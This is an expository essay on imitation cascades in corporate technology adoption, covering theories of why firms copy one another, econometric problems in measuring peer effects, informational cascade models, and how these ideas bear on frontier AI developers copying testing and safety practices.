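# Imitation Cascades in Corporate Technology Adoption and What They Imply for AI Risk

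## How practices spread from firm to firm

An imitation cascade is a series of adoptions in which each firm's adoption makes the next firm's more likely. Economists, sociologists and management scholars have looked for cascades in foreign investment, mergers, accounting and soft drinks. They disagree about how much of what they find is imitation, and about why firms imitate.

Suppose six parcel carriers serve the same country, and all collect a signature at the door. In January, carrier A stops, and its drivers start leaving the parcel on the step and photographing it. By December, carriers B, C, D and E have also stopped collecting signatures. Only F, which delivers a lot of medicines, still requires one.

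Four explanations fit these facts. B, C, D and E may have learned from A that the losses are probably bearable, since A is a big firm with good records of lost parcels and it kept the new practice up for months. They may have feared losing business to A, whose drivers now make more stops in an hour and which can undercut everyone else. They may have wanted to look like proper modern carriers to retailers and investors who had begun to treat the photograph as normal. Or they may not have been responding to A at all. If one insurer covers all six firms and announced over the winter that it would accept a photograph as proof of delivery, every carrier had the same new reason to change its practice, and A was merely the quickest. The dates alone fit all four explanations equally well, an identification problem that occurs throughout this field.

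### The terms

*Adoption* is a firm's decision to start using a technology or practice. The example contains five adoptions, since leaving parcels without a signature is as much a practice as collecting signatures was. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption across a group of firms over time, whatever its cause. The spread to five of the six carriers in twelve months is therefore diffusion under all four explanations, including the insurer's announcement.

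A *common shock*, such as the insurer's announcement, is an event that moves several firms at once and can look like imitation. In principle, researchers can check for one by asking what would have happened without A. If the other four would still have stopped collecting signatures at about the same time, nobody imitated anybody. Researchers can misread real cases. When the Enron scandal of 2001 brought down the audit firm Arthur Andersen, its clients left in a rush, which Jensen (2006) attributed to anxious companies copying one another. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021) object in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism* that Andersen was collapsing and its clients had little choice but to leave, whatever the others did.

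A *peer effect* is the causal effect of other firms' behaviour on one firm's behaviour. An example is how much more likely carrier D was to drop signatures because A, B and C had dropped them. The effect can also be negative. Carrier F might have kept its signatures because everyone else had dropped them, and advertised the fact. Machokoto and colleagues find that a firm's spending on research and development responds to what its peers spend.

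*Herding* describes the group. Many actors converge on the same choice because they respond to one another, for any reason. One carrier reacting to A is a peer effect and no herd; four carriers ending up in the same place by watching each other is a herd. The *imitation cascade* adds a sequence in which the pressure builds. If the six managers had sounded each other out at a trade fair and all dropped signatures the following Monday, they would have herded without any cascade. In the example as told, C had two carriers to look at where B had only one, and on any of the first three explanations that gave C a stronger push than B. (The *informational cascade* of economic theory is a narrower thing, the case in which firms ignore their own information because others' choices seem to outweigh it.)

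*Rival-triggered adoption* occurs when a firm adopts a practice because a competitor's adoption has changed the firm's own payoff. Suppose B loses a large shoe retailer to A's lower prices. B may then stop collecting signatures too, even if it already knows exactly what thefts of unsigned parcels will cost and has nothing to learn from A. A's move has changed what B earns with and without the practice, rather than what B believes about it, as it would if B were learning from A. The same pressure can make a firm adopt early, before a rival does.

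### Information and rivalry

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) gives the standard division of theories of imitation, sorting proposals from several disciplines into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others that seem better informed. In rivalry-based theories, firms imitate competitors to keep up with them or to reduce competition. Firms that adopt the same practice in response to a common shock fit neither group, since they are not imitating each other.

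The two groups differ on who gets copied. If firms copy for information, they should copy whoever looks best informed. In the parcel trade, that is the big carrier with years of loss records, even for a small firm that never competes with it. A tiny carrier that dropped signatures should draw few followers. If firms copy because of rivalry, they should copy the firms most like themselves. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, an earlier paper by the same two scholars (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999), gives two reasons for this. The first comes from Knickerbocker's 1973 work on American companies that followed each other abroad. As long as rivals match each other's moves, none ends up better or worse off, so matching is the low-risk choice. The second is that similar firms can more easily limit competition tacitly. Two firms that meet in many markets can also punish each other in all of them, which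 gives both a reason to compete less aggressively.

They also differ on when the copying should end. Copying for information rests on a belief, so better evidence can stop it. If the insurer published figures showing that thefts had doubled, the remaining carriers would hold off, and some of the five might go back to signatures. Copying out of rivalry ends when the close competitors have all matched one another. A firm that loses no business by staying out has no rivalry reason to copy, and F may be such a firm if pharmacies insist on a signature. The theft figures might make little difference to B, which could prefer paying for stolen parcels to losing its retailers.

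### Copying for legitimacy

Research on the wish to look like a proper carrier starts with *The Iron Cage Revisited*, in which the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike, a result they called isomorphism. They described three processes that cause it. In the coercive process, governments or other powerful bodies push organisations to become alike. In the normative process, the pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same training from one employer to the next. In the mimetic process, which is closest to the parcel example, organisations that are unsure what to do model themselves on others. Boxenbaum points out in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many later researchers reversed this argument and treated isomorphism as a cause of diffusion, when the original claim was that diffusion may produce isomorphism.

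The theory's distinctive claim is that firms' motives change as a practice spreads. Early adopters want better performance, but DiMaggio and Powell wrote that the field reaches a threshold beyond which "adoption provides legitimacy rather than improves performance". *Patterns In The Diffusion Of Strategies Across Organizations* (O'Neill, Pouder and Buchholtz, 1998) takes this passage as its starting point. Firm A dropped signatures to save money, while Firm E, eleven months later, may have done so because retailers had started to ask why it hadn't.

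On this account, firms copy organisations that others in the field look up to, and practices that are already common. Bad results do little to slow the spread, because firms stopped adopting the practice for its results some time ago. O'Neill and colleagues use this to explain why mergers and downsizing kept spreading although, by their reading of the research, most downsizings had not worked and mergers often fell short of their aims. Drawing on work by Oliver, they also argue that organisations that depend on powerful stakeholders will resist a change that would hurt those stakeholders. F and its pharmacies would be an example. The copying therefore ends when it has reached every firm whose audience cares about the practice, or when the audience changes its mind.

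This is hard to distinguish from copying for information. Asaba and Lieberman put legitimacy and information costs under one heading, partly because a firm that copies a respected firm saves the cost of searching for its own answer. They also describe a motive that belongs more to managers than to firms. A manager seldom loses a job for making the same mistake as competitors, but is blamed for being wrong when they were right. A manager at E who thought photographs were a bad idea could have dropped signatures just to avoid that blame.

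### Whom firms copy

The theories disagree about who gets copied, so researchers can test them by looking at which firms the others imitate. Asaba and Lieberman did this with the Japanese soft drink industry, where copying was common. The ten largest Japanese producers had product lines about twice as similar as those of the ten largest American producers (0.87 against 0.41 on the paper's index, where 1 means identical). In 1985, a small Japanese producer introduced a honey drink, which gained ground slowly until Suntory, a much better-known company, launched a honey-and-lemon drink in 1986. By 1989, 28 firms were bringing out honey drinks of their own.

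The data covered 48 manufacturers monthly from 1985 to 1991. Asaba and Lieberman estimated each firm's monthly chance of launching a product from the number of launches by other firms in the previous six months, the longest time marketing staff said it takes to copy a product. They also tested whether launches had more influence when they came from the five largest firms, firms in the follower's size class, or firms with the same industry of origin, such as brewing or dairy. The estimates controlled for the month because launches bunched in March and September, when convenience stores restocked their shelves, whether or not firms were copying each other.

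Which firms a company followed depended on how new the product was. When firms first entered a brand-new product category, they followed the five largest firms, and launches by firms of similar size or origin had no detectable influence. When they added to an established category, launches by the largest firms no longer mattered and they followed firms of the same origin. Asaba and Lieberman interpret this as firms copying for information while it is unclear whether a drink will sell, and out of rivalry after demand is established.

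That reading is sensible, but the test does not cleanly separate learning from rivalry. Asaba and Lieberman allow that a large firm's entry may build demand for a new drink as well as reveal it. If so, its entry changes what followers can earn, and following the leader is no longer a sure sign of learning. Firms of the same origin also see the market in similar ways, so a brewer might find another brewer's launch informative as well as threatening. Asaba and Lieberman acknowledge in a footnote that their results show firms making similar launches but do not establish that the firms imitated each other.

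Other studies find firms avoiding their rivals' choices. Barnett and colleagues followed 527 former Andersen clients after Andersen's fall forced them all to choose a new auditor from the remaining big four at once. If an auditor already served one of a company's slightly smaller rivals, the odds that the company would choose it were 17.5% lower. When a larger rival arrived from Andersen, the odds that an existing client would leave the auditor rose by 61%. Both estimates are statistically weak, significant only at the 10% level. The likely reason is also particular to auditing, since an auditor sees its clients' secrets and could leak them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that close competitors always copy each other.

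In *The Structure of Competition*, Hsieh and Vermeulen (2013) report that some earlier studies found firms copying their direct competitors, some found firms avoiding them, and some found no clear influence. They suggest that the effect depends on how a firm's rivals relate to one another. In data on Chinese drug makers entering new product markets and Taiwanese computer-hardware makers entering new regions of China, a firm was more likely to follow its competitors into a market if those competitors also competed with each other. Their explanation is that such rivals look like a group, and managers fear being the one who stayed out. The effect was weaker when the rivals had a history of competing intensely, presumably because the new market then looked less profitable.

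The informational and legitimacy accounts both rely on a link between uncertainty and imitation, but that link is disputed. *Reconceptualizing imitation* (2023), a review in the *Academy of Management Annals*, lists it among the field's unexamined assumptions, along with the ideas that imitation is easy and that it is what weak firms do.

### Why the question matters for AI

Only a few companies build the most capable general AI models. These *frontier developers* compete for the same customers and staff and watch one another's releases closely, so each is likely to notice quickly what the others do about safety. They could copy both unsafe practices and safety practices. An *unsafe practice* is one that raises the risk of harm to others, whatever it is called, such as cutting the time spent testing a new model before release. A *safety practice* lowers that risk. One example is adopting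 a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do if it finds them.

When several AI developers shorten their testing one after another, the best way to respond depends on why they did it. If they took a rival's brief testing as evidence that long testing finds little, publishing what long testing does find might stop others from following. If they were trying to keep pace with rivals, that evidence would do much less, and they would need some assurance that their rivals would test for longer too. If a shortage of computing power had forced them all to cut testing, persuading the first developer to restore its old schedule would not change what the others did. The reasons also matter when a safeguard spreads. Developers who publish a safety framework because customers expect one will keep doing so as long as customers ask, whether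 or not it makes their models safer.

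## Telling imitation from coincidence

The dates on which the parcel carriers stopped collecting signatures cannot show whether the later ones were copying A. Economists who want to measure copying usually start from the *linear-in-means model*, an equation in which a firm's choice depends partly on the average choice of its peers:

yᵢ = a + b·mᵢ + c·xᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is firm i's adoption, such as the percentage of parcels a carrier delivers without a signature or its chance of dropping signatures altogether. The term mᵢ is the average adoption of the firm's peers, excluding the firm itself. The term xᵢ is a characteristic that researchers can observe, such as the share of deliveries that go to pharmacies, and c is its effect. The constant a is the starting level common to all firms, and eᵢ is everything about the firm that researchers cannot observe.

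The quantity to estimate is b, the *reaction slope*, which is the change in a firm's own adoption caused by a one-point change in its peers' adoption. If b is 0.5 and a carrier's rivals start leaving ten more parcels in every hundred without a signature, the carrier will leave five more in every hundred without one. If b is zero, firms are not imitating their peers. Fitting the equation to data on y and x gives a value for b, but that value can be badly wrong.

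### How a slope appears without imitation

Suppose two countries, North and South, have three carriers each, and no carrier responds to what the others do. The insurer in North accepts a photograph as proof of delivery, and the insurer in South does not. The northern carriers leave 50, 60 and 70% of their parcels unsigned, so their rivals average 65, 60 and 55%. The southern carriers leave 10, 20 and 30% unsigned, so their rivals average 25, 20 and 15%. Regressing each carrier's share on its rivals' average across all six carriers gives a slope of 0.88. The true b is zero, but the slope looks like very strong imitation because the northern insurer's decision is a common shock that raised each northern carrier's share and its rivals' shares together.

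Controlling for the insurer doesn't fix the estimate. If researchers compare carriers only with others in the same country, the slope becomes −2, as though each carrier were doing the opposite of its rivals. The negative slope is purely arithmetic. Each carrier's peer average leaves out its own figure, so the carrier with the highest figure in a country always has the lowest peer average. Caeyers and Fafchamps (2016), in *Exclusion Bias in the Estimation of Peer Effects*, call this exclusion bias, and it pulls estimates of imitation downward.

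Similar firms also tend to cluster, which can produce a slope even when no shared event affects them. If cautious carriers tend to serve pharmacies, and researchers count carriers with the same kind of customer as peers, then cautious carriers will have cautious peers even if no carrier copies another.

Even after ruling out common shocks and clustering, researchers face what the economist Charles Manski in 1993 called the *reflection problem*. Each firm's choice affects its rivals' average, and their choices affect its own. A carrier might also respond to what its rivals are like, apart from what they do. Suppose x measures how short of drivers a carrier is. A carrier might drop signatures because its short-handed rivals have dropped them, or because short-handed rivals deliver late and it sees a chance to win their customers by delivering faster. The model can allow for this second response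 with a term d times the peers' average x. But if everyone in a group responds to the same group average, average adoption depends only on average x, so researchers can't separate the effects of the two. They can estimate only how strongly a firm's adoption goes with the group's average x, beyond the effect of its own x, which equals (bc + d)/(1 − b). With c equal to 1, this number is 1 under both strong imitation (b = 0.5, d = 0) and no imitation (b = 0, d = 1).

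In their survey *Peer Effects in Networks*, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2019) separate this problem from common shocks and clustering, which they treat as the central difficulty. The distinction is useful because some remedies fix one but not the other.

### Remedies and their assumptions

Most remedies rely on something that changes the peers' adoption and affects the firm only through that change. Economists call this an *instrument*. A fire at A's depot that destroys its signature scanners might be one, since A would have to stop collecting signatures for a reason unrelated to B. If B then stops too, B is probably reacting to A. The inference fails if the fire also sends some of A's customers to B, because B might then stop collecting signatures to save its drivers time. Researchers can test whether an instrument changes the peers' adoption, but they can only argue that it doesn't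 affect the firm in some other way.

Close shareholder votes can also help separate imitation from coincidence. If a proposal passes at one carrier with 50.5% of the vote and fails at another with 49.5%, the carriers are probably much alike and luck decided which of them adopted. Researchers can compare what the rivals of each do next, as some have with proposals on corporate social responsibility. They have to assume that nobody could push a vote over the threshold, and they learn only about firms whose shareholders were evenly split. Firms in the comparison group may also copy the practice, which makes its effect look smaller. Grieser, Spyridopoulos and Zekhnini, in *The Epidemiology of Financial Constraints and Corporate Investment*, devised a version of the threshold design that accounts for such spillovers. They found that when companies had trouble raising money, about half of the resulting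 fall in investment came from effects passed along the production network.

Network structure offers a way around the reflection problem. Suppose B competes with C, and C competes with D, but B and D serve different regions and never meet. If D runs short of drivers, that can affect B only by changing what C does, so D's shortage works as an instrument for C's choice. Firms in a network don't all share one set of peers, so average adoption among a firm's peers is no longer tied exactly to their average x. Bramoullé and colleagues stress that the method works only after researchers have dealt with common shocks and clustering. It also needs an accurate map of who competes with whom. If B and D do compete somewhere the researchers missed, D's shortage affects B directly.

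Researchers can also tell a random half of a sample of firms how many competitors have adopted a technology, then compare the two halves. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 3,000 Italian firms. A common shock affects both halves equally, so it cannot explain a difference between them. However, the comparison measures how firms respond to what they expect of their rivals, and firms that say they will adopt may not do so.

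### How companies copy each other's borrowing

Leary and Roberts (2014), in *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?*, applied the instrument method to corporate leverage, the share of a company's funding that is debt. Their data covered 9,126 American companies from 1965 to 2008. They treated companies as peers if they were in the same narrowly defined industry, and the median industry had eight companies.

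They considered using events such as an oil spill or the accidental death of a chief executive, but these are rare and affect rivals directly, for example through new regulation after a spill. They chose share prices instead, because a company whose shares have done well tends to issue more shares, which lowers its leverage. They removed the parts of each company's return that moved with the whole market and with its industry, leaving the part specific to that company. Their instrument was the average of this remainder among a company's peers in the previous year. The correlation between a company's return and its industry's was 0.37 before this adjustment and 0.02 after it, so little of any common shock was left.

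A one-standard-deviation increase in peers' average leverage raised a company's own leverage by 10 percentage points, or 0.73 points for each one-point increase among peers. The average company's leverage was about 27%, and none of the usual determinants of borrowing had as large an effect. Companies also copied particular transactions. A one-standard-deviation increase in peers' tendency to issue shares made a company 4.6 percentage points more likely to issue shares itself.

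In one test of the instrument, Leary and Roberts used the share prices of the peers' customers, choosing customers in other industries that bought nothing from the company being studied. The effect shrank a little but remained. When they replaced those customers with random companies in the same industries, it mostly disappeared, although more of the random draws were statistically significant than chance alone should produce. In another test, companies changed their leverage when their peers' leverage had changed, but hardly at all when only the peers' share prices had moved. Leary and Roberts take this as evidence that companies respond to what their peers do rather than to what their peers are like, but they concede that it doesn't settle the matter.

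They then split each industry into leaders (the top third by profitability, market share or stock return) and followers (the rest). When leaders' leverage rose by one standard deviation more than usual, followers' leverage rose by roughly 8 points. Leaders showed no significant response to followers, but this second result is less firm. In two of the three tests of the leaders' response, followers' share prices only weakly predicted followers' own borrowing, so those tests could have missed a modest response.

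The same instrument showed no copying in investment, research spending or dividends. Leary and Roberts count this in its favour, since a hidden common shock to business opportunities should have shown up in investment. Bustamante and Frésard (2017), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, found copying in investment with a different instrument. To estimate how a furniture maker in Austin responds to a rival in Boston, for example, they used the investment of Boston companies in unrelated trades such as footwear. Those companies and the rival share local business news that the Austin firm presumably doesn't hear. Among more than 6,000 public companies, a one-standard-deviation rise in peers' investment raised a company's own investment by 10% of the average. When Bustamante and Frésard replaced the true rivals with random companies from the same cities, the effect vanished.

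Bustamante and Frésard's theory offers an explanation for the disagreement. A firm that copies in order to learn should ignore changes in a rival's behaviour that are uninformative about its own prospects. Researchers choose firm-specific share price movements as an instrument to isolate such changes. An instrument that excludes common shocks well may therefore also exclude the occasions when firms learn from each other. Leary and Roberts acknowledge part of this in a footnote. Learning can explain their results only if managers cannot tell which of their peers' moves have causes specific to the peer.

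Later estimates for leverage are smaller. *When Do Peers Matter?* applied the Leary and Roberts instrument to 47 countries between 1990 and 2011 and found a response of about 5 points per standard deviation, half the American figure. This helps confirm that the pattern isn't peculiar to the United States, but any flaw in the instrument would affect both estimates.

*Analyst Coverage Networks and Corporate Financial Policies* (2024) used a network in which companies were peers if the same stock analysts covered them. Peer groups overlap only partly, so a company's peers can have other peers that it does not share. The study found that companies respond to their peers' choices, and that the response weakened when brokerages closed and companies lost shared analysts. The closures had little to do with any one company's borrowing, so the weaker response is good evidence that analysts carry information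 between the companies they cover.

Grieser, Hadlock and colleagues (2022), in *Network effects in corporate financial policies*, also used the fact that each company has its own set of peers, and estimated a reaction slope of about 0.20. They call this moderate but substantive, and argue that earlier estimates were substantially too high. Both 0.20 and 0.73 describe companies copying each other, but the difference matters because the effects compound as companies react to each other's reactions.

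### What a reaction slope implies

Suppose something pushes every firm in a group to raise its adoption by s points. Each firm's rivals have now risen by s, so each firm adds b·s more. That raises the rivals' average again, so each firm adds a further b²·s, and so on. If D is the total rise once everyone has finished reacting, it consists of the original push plus b times the rise in the rivals' average, which is also D:

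D = s + b·D, so D = s / (1 − b)

When a push reaches all firms, imitation multiplies its effect by 1/(1 − b). If b = 0.5 and an insurer's announcement would lead each carrier, acting alone, to raise its share of unsigned parcels by 10 percentage points, imitation brings the increase to 20 points.

A push to a single firm has a weaker effect. Suppose one of N firms adopts for certain, having had no chance of adopting before, and let r be the rise in each other firm's chance of adopting. Each of those other firms has N − 1 peers. One is the adopter, which has risen by 1, and the remaining N − 2 have each risen by r. The firm responds to the average:

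r = b·(1 + (N − 2)·r) / (N − 1)

Collecting the terms in r gives

r = b / (N − 1 − b(N − 2))

The matrix algebra in Leary and Roberts's appendix gives the same expression. For the six parcel carriers with b = 0.5, r is 0.5/(5 − 2), or about 17 points. Ten of those points are the direct response to A, and the other seven come from the carriers reacting to one another. A's move produces an average of 0.83 extra adoptions among the other five carriers. If A already had a 40% chance of dropping signatures, its adoption raises that chance by only 60 points, and the 17 points fall to 10.

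| Reaction slope | A push to all firms is multiplied by | One of six firms adopts: rise for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Grieser and colleagues) | 1.25 | 5 points |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 17 points |
| 0.73 (Leary and Roberts) | 3.7 | 35 points |

The multiplier makes sense only if b is below 1, since otherwise each round of reactions is at least as large as the one before. Leary and Roberts give the unscaled slope for only one measure, market leverage, which values a company's shares at their market price. Dividing their other estimates by the standard deviations in their summary statistics gives a slope of about 1.06 for leverage based on accounting values and 1.3 for yearly changes in market leverage. The margins of error include values below 1. Still, slopes above 1 would imply that companies' borrowing spirals without limit, which it doesn't, so these figures are a reason to take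 the lower estimate from networks more seriously.

The second formula treats all peers as equally influential, which Leary and Roberts's findings on leaders contradict. Suppose the leader has weight w in every other firm's average and the remaining firms split the rest equally. When the leader adopts, r becomes bw/(1 − b(1 − w)). In the parcel example, an equal share is w = 0.2, which gives 17 points as before. If A counts for half of the average, r rises to 33 points. If A also ignores the small carriers, as the leaders seemed to do in the borrowing data, a small carrier that drops signatures raises the chance for each of the other four by only about 8 points and doesn't change A's. With a strong leader, the effect of an adoption depends at least as much on who adopts as on b.

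### Angrist's critique

The economist Joshua Angrist doubts that much of this research measures what it is meant to. *The Perils of Peer Effects* (2014) shows that when researchers regress individuals' outcomes on their own group's average, with the individual included, the slope is always 1. It would be 1 for the North and South carriers even with no imitation. If researchers leave the individual out of the average, the slope shows how alike the group's members are, but not why. Angrist trusts designs that change peers' characteristics in a way unrelated to the individual's own, and in his reading these have "mostly uncovered little" of social significance.

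Bramoullé and colleagues reply that Angrist's counterexample to the method is a known special case in which no one could identify b, and that researchers can usually identify it when peers form a network. They don't dispute the danger of common shocks. Exclusion bias also matters for Angrist's verdict, because it lowers estimates and can hide real imitation. Much of the evidence he reviewed came from schools. Pupils don't compete for customers, so small effects in classrooms are weak evidence that rivalry between firms has small effects.

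Angrist's objection to plain regressions on peers' averages seems right to me for this literature, since the slope is uninformative about imitation without a source of variation that reaches only the peers.

Bramoullé and colleagues also warn that a correctly measured b needn't imply a multiplier. Suppose each carrier dislikes standing out and settles halfway between the percentage it would prefer and its rivals' average, so its reaction slope is 0.5. If the insurer's announcement raises every carrier's preferred percentage by 10 points, each carrier moves 5 points at first, then 2.5 more as its rivals move, and ends up 10 points higher, where it would have gone without any imitation. If instead unsigned delivery becomes more profitable as more rivals adopt it, which economists call *strategic complementarity*, the same slope turns a 10-point push into 20. The data on who responds to whom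 look the same in both cases. So the first formula gives the right answer only when s is the movement firms would make before reacting to each other, and measuring that takes some knowledge of why they imitate.

### Engineers at Microsoft

Adoption can be strongly associated with peers while the reaction slope remains unknown, as a recent study shows. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft software engineers between January and April 2026 as the company rolled out Copilot CLI, a tool that writes and edits code semi-autonomously from typed instructions. The study covers individuals inside one company, so it isn't direct evidence about firms copying firms.

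The researchers modelled the *hazard rate*, the chance that someone who has not yet adopted the tool does so in a given week. They compared engineers by how many colleagues had used the tool in the previous two weeks, controlling for the week, the engineer's division, seniority, years at Microsoft, coding activity and past use of a related tool. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than when none had. The odds were 82% higher when the engineer's direct manager had used it, and 54% higher when at least a quarter of the colleagues who regularly reviewed code with the engineer had. Odds are not probabilities. If an engineer with no such colleagues had a 2% chance of starting in a given week, odds 216% higher would correspond to a chance of about 6%.

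Part of the identification problem does not arise here, because an engineer who has not yet used the tool cannot have set the example that led colleagues to start using it two weeks earlier. Week controls also remove the effect of anything that influenced the whole company at once, such as a public launch.

The controls for divisions would not catch common shocks to smaller groups, such as a hundred engineers sharing a project that suits the tool, or a senior manager telling them to try it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also write that they cannot separate peer influence from the tendency of similar engineers to work together, and that managers' use may reflect directives. Yet they state in their abstract that first use "spread primarily through social networks", which is a stronger claim than their design allows. If engineers learned mainly by watching colleagues work, the association with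 code reviewers' use should be the strongest, but it is the weakest. A signal or instruction sent down a reporting line would produce the ranking that the study found, but a group norm might too.

The data cannot support the title of LeadDev's article about the study, *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), because the researchers had no measure of mandates to compare with peer use. In the article, the psychologist Cat Hicks makes the good point that some engineers try a tool because their colleagues seem excited by it and others because they fear looking foolish or angering their boss, but the adoption figures look the same in the short run.

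The percentages are not values of b either, so they can't be used in the formulas. Microsoft could have estimated a reaction slope by giving early access to engineers chosen by lottery and then tracking their colleagues. The number of early users in each group would then have differed only by chance.

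## Copying others for what they may know

A reaction slope measures how strongly firms respond to one another but not why. Firms may copy one another because a firm's choice reveals some of what it knows. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed how learning from others' choices can lead sensible people into the same mistake. People in an informational cascade ignore their own evidence, so others can no longer learn anything from their choices.

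### The model step by step

Leaving aside F's pharmacies, suppose that dropping signatures is equally likely to be profitable for all six parcel carriers or to lose money for all six. Each carrier runs a private trial on a few streets, and the result is right 70% of the time. Economists call this kind of private evidence a *signal*. The carriers decide in alphabetical order, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not their trial results or later profits. No carrier's profit depends on what the others do, so the only reason to watch them is to learn whether dropping signatures pays. A carrier drops signatures if it thinks the practice is more likely than not to pay, and tosses a coin if the chances are even.

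Carrier A has only its own trial to go on, so it follows the result, and the others can work out that result from its choice. Suppose A drops signatures. If B's trial also went well, B drops them too. If B's trial went badly, B has one good result and one bad result that are equally reliable, so it tosses a coin.

C knows that A's trial went well, and that B's probably did, although B may have had a bad result and let the coin decide. If the practice pays, B follows A with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85. If it doesn't, B follows A with probability 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65. The odds that the practice pays, judging only by these two choices, are

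(0.7/0.3) × (0.85/0.65) ≈ 3.05 to 1,

or about 75%. A bad trial of C's own multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, which brings them down to 1.31 to 1, or about 57%. That is still better than even, so C drops signatures against its own evidence. It would obviously also drop them after a good trial. Since C does the same thing either way, D learns nothing from C's choice and is in exactly C's position. D, E and F all follow, as would a thousandth carrier.

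If A and B choose differently, their evidence cancels out and C is in the same position as A was. This repeats with each new pair of carriers until both members of a pair agree. If the practice pays, A and B both drop signatures with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, both keep them with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and split with the remaining probability of 0.21.

| Carriers that have decided | Cascade towards the right choice | Cascade towards the wrong choice | No cascade yet |
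|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| Very many | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

So about a quarter of cascades end up wrong, even though every carrier reasons correctly. Watching the others barely helps, since a carrier late in the sequence is right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for A, which had only its own trial.

### How little the followers learn

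If 25 carriers showed each other their trial results, the majority result would be correct about 98% of the time. In a cascade, the later carriers rely on the choices of just two carriers, and the other trial results are not shared.

Banerjee illustrates this waste with two neighbouring restaurants. A hundred diners know that the one on the left has a 51% chance of being better. Each also has a private tip, and 99 of the tips favour the restaurant on the right. The one diner whose tip favours the left chooses first and goes left. The second diner's tip cancels out the first's, so the second diner relies on the original odds and also goes left, as do the other 98. If the second diner had followed their own tip, everyone after would have gone right. Banerjee calls this harm to later diners a *herd externality*. He shows that in a large enough group, people who don't yet know their place in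 the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

Small changes in how the early firms behave have large effects. In the parcel example, 25% of cascades are wrong when B tosses a coin to settle tied evidence. If B trusted its own trial instead, that share would fall to 16%, because each early choice would reveal a trial result for certain.

An industry does worse when the first firm to decide is slightly better informed than the rest. If firm A's trials are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, B should follow A even after a bad trial of its own. Every later firm should do the same, so the whole industry is right only 71% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that everyone after B would be better off if the first firm were slightly worse informed than the others, because B would then use its own evidence. They also expect the best-informed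 firm to move first, since it gains least from waiting to see what others do. This could explain why Japanese drink makers entering a new category followed the five largest firms.

### How a cascade ends

The thousandth carrier to drop signatures adds nothing to the evidence for dropping them. The odds stay at 3.05 to 1 no matter how many carriers join, so a little outside information can be enough to end the cascade.

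Suppose the insurer publishes a study of thefts suggesting that unsigned delivery loses money, and everyone knows such studies are right only 60% of the time. The study is weaker evidence than any one carrier's trial, yet it lowers the odds from 3.05 to about 2. If the next carrier's own trial went badly, the odds fall to 0.87 and it keeps collecting signatures. If its trial went well, it stops. Carriers' choices depend on their own evidence again, so other carriers can learn from them. A study would need to be right more than about 57% of the time to have this effect. One that is right 90% of the time would reverse the cascade immediately, since even a carrier whose trial went well would keep collecting signatures.

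Repeated public evidence corrects most mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often the thousandth decision-maker is in a correct cascade when private signals are right 75% of the time. Without any public information, the figure is 81%. It rises to 86% with an average of one public signal of the same quality over the thousand decisions, and to 98% with an average of ten.

The timing of public evidence also matters. After a cascade has begun, public evidence helps every firm that has yet to decide, because new choices no longer reveal what firms privately know. Weak evidence published before any firm has decided can do harm, because it sways the first firm's choice, which then reveals less about that firm's own signal. Later firms may lose more from this than they gain from the evidence.

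Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible real case of a cascade reversal. In a New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. This could have been a cascade that ended when new information arrived. It could also have happened without any copying, if each grower planted the corn for its yield and gave it up after tasting it.

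Imitation out of rivalry is harder to stop with information. Suppose the insurer's study proves to every carrier that dropping signatures costs it £1 million a year in stolen parcels, but a carrier that still collects them loses £400,000 a year in business to each rival that doesn't. With two such rivals, a carrier loses £800,000 by holding out, so it should keep its signatures. With three, it loses £1.2 million, so it should drop them, even though it knows the practice is bad business for all of them. Each further adoption raises the cost of holding out, whereas further adoptions in a cascade don't make anyone more confident in the practice. The study would stop the copying only if it showed that thefts cost more than the lost business.

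### Choices and signals that vary in strength

In the parcel example, a carrier can only keep signatures or drop them, which hides how confident it is. Real carriers could choose what share of parcels to leave unsigned. If a carrier that followed the crowd against its own trial left only 30% of its parcels unsigned while confident carriers left 80%, the next carrier could tell that the first one's trial had gone badly. Evidence would keep building up, and Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge a result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right choice when there is a continuous range of options. Chari and Kehoe (2002) reply in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herds can return if investors choose when to move, instead of moving in a fixed order as in the early models.

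Walden and Browne (2009), in *Sequential Adoption Theory*, keep the yes-or-no choice but let the private evidence vary in strength. They simulated firms choosing in sequence between two technologies, with 100 firms in each of 1,000 runs. The first firm was right about 69% of the time, the 24th 93% and the 100th 96%. Occasionally a firm has strong enough evidence to choose against the majority, and later firms give its choice more weight because they can infer how strong that evidence must have been. The study has no data on real firms, so it can show only what would happen if firms reasoned this way.

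Walden and Browne tested this by making the 25th firm do the opposite of the 24th in every run. The share of firms choosing correctly fell from 93% at the 24th firm to 59% at the 26th, which was lower than at the first firm. Accuracy then recovered. Walden and Browne argue that a contrary choice disrupts wrong cascades more than right ones, because after a right cascade breaks, the next firms' own evidence will probably lead them back to it.

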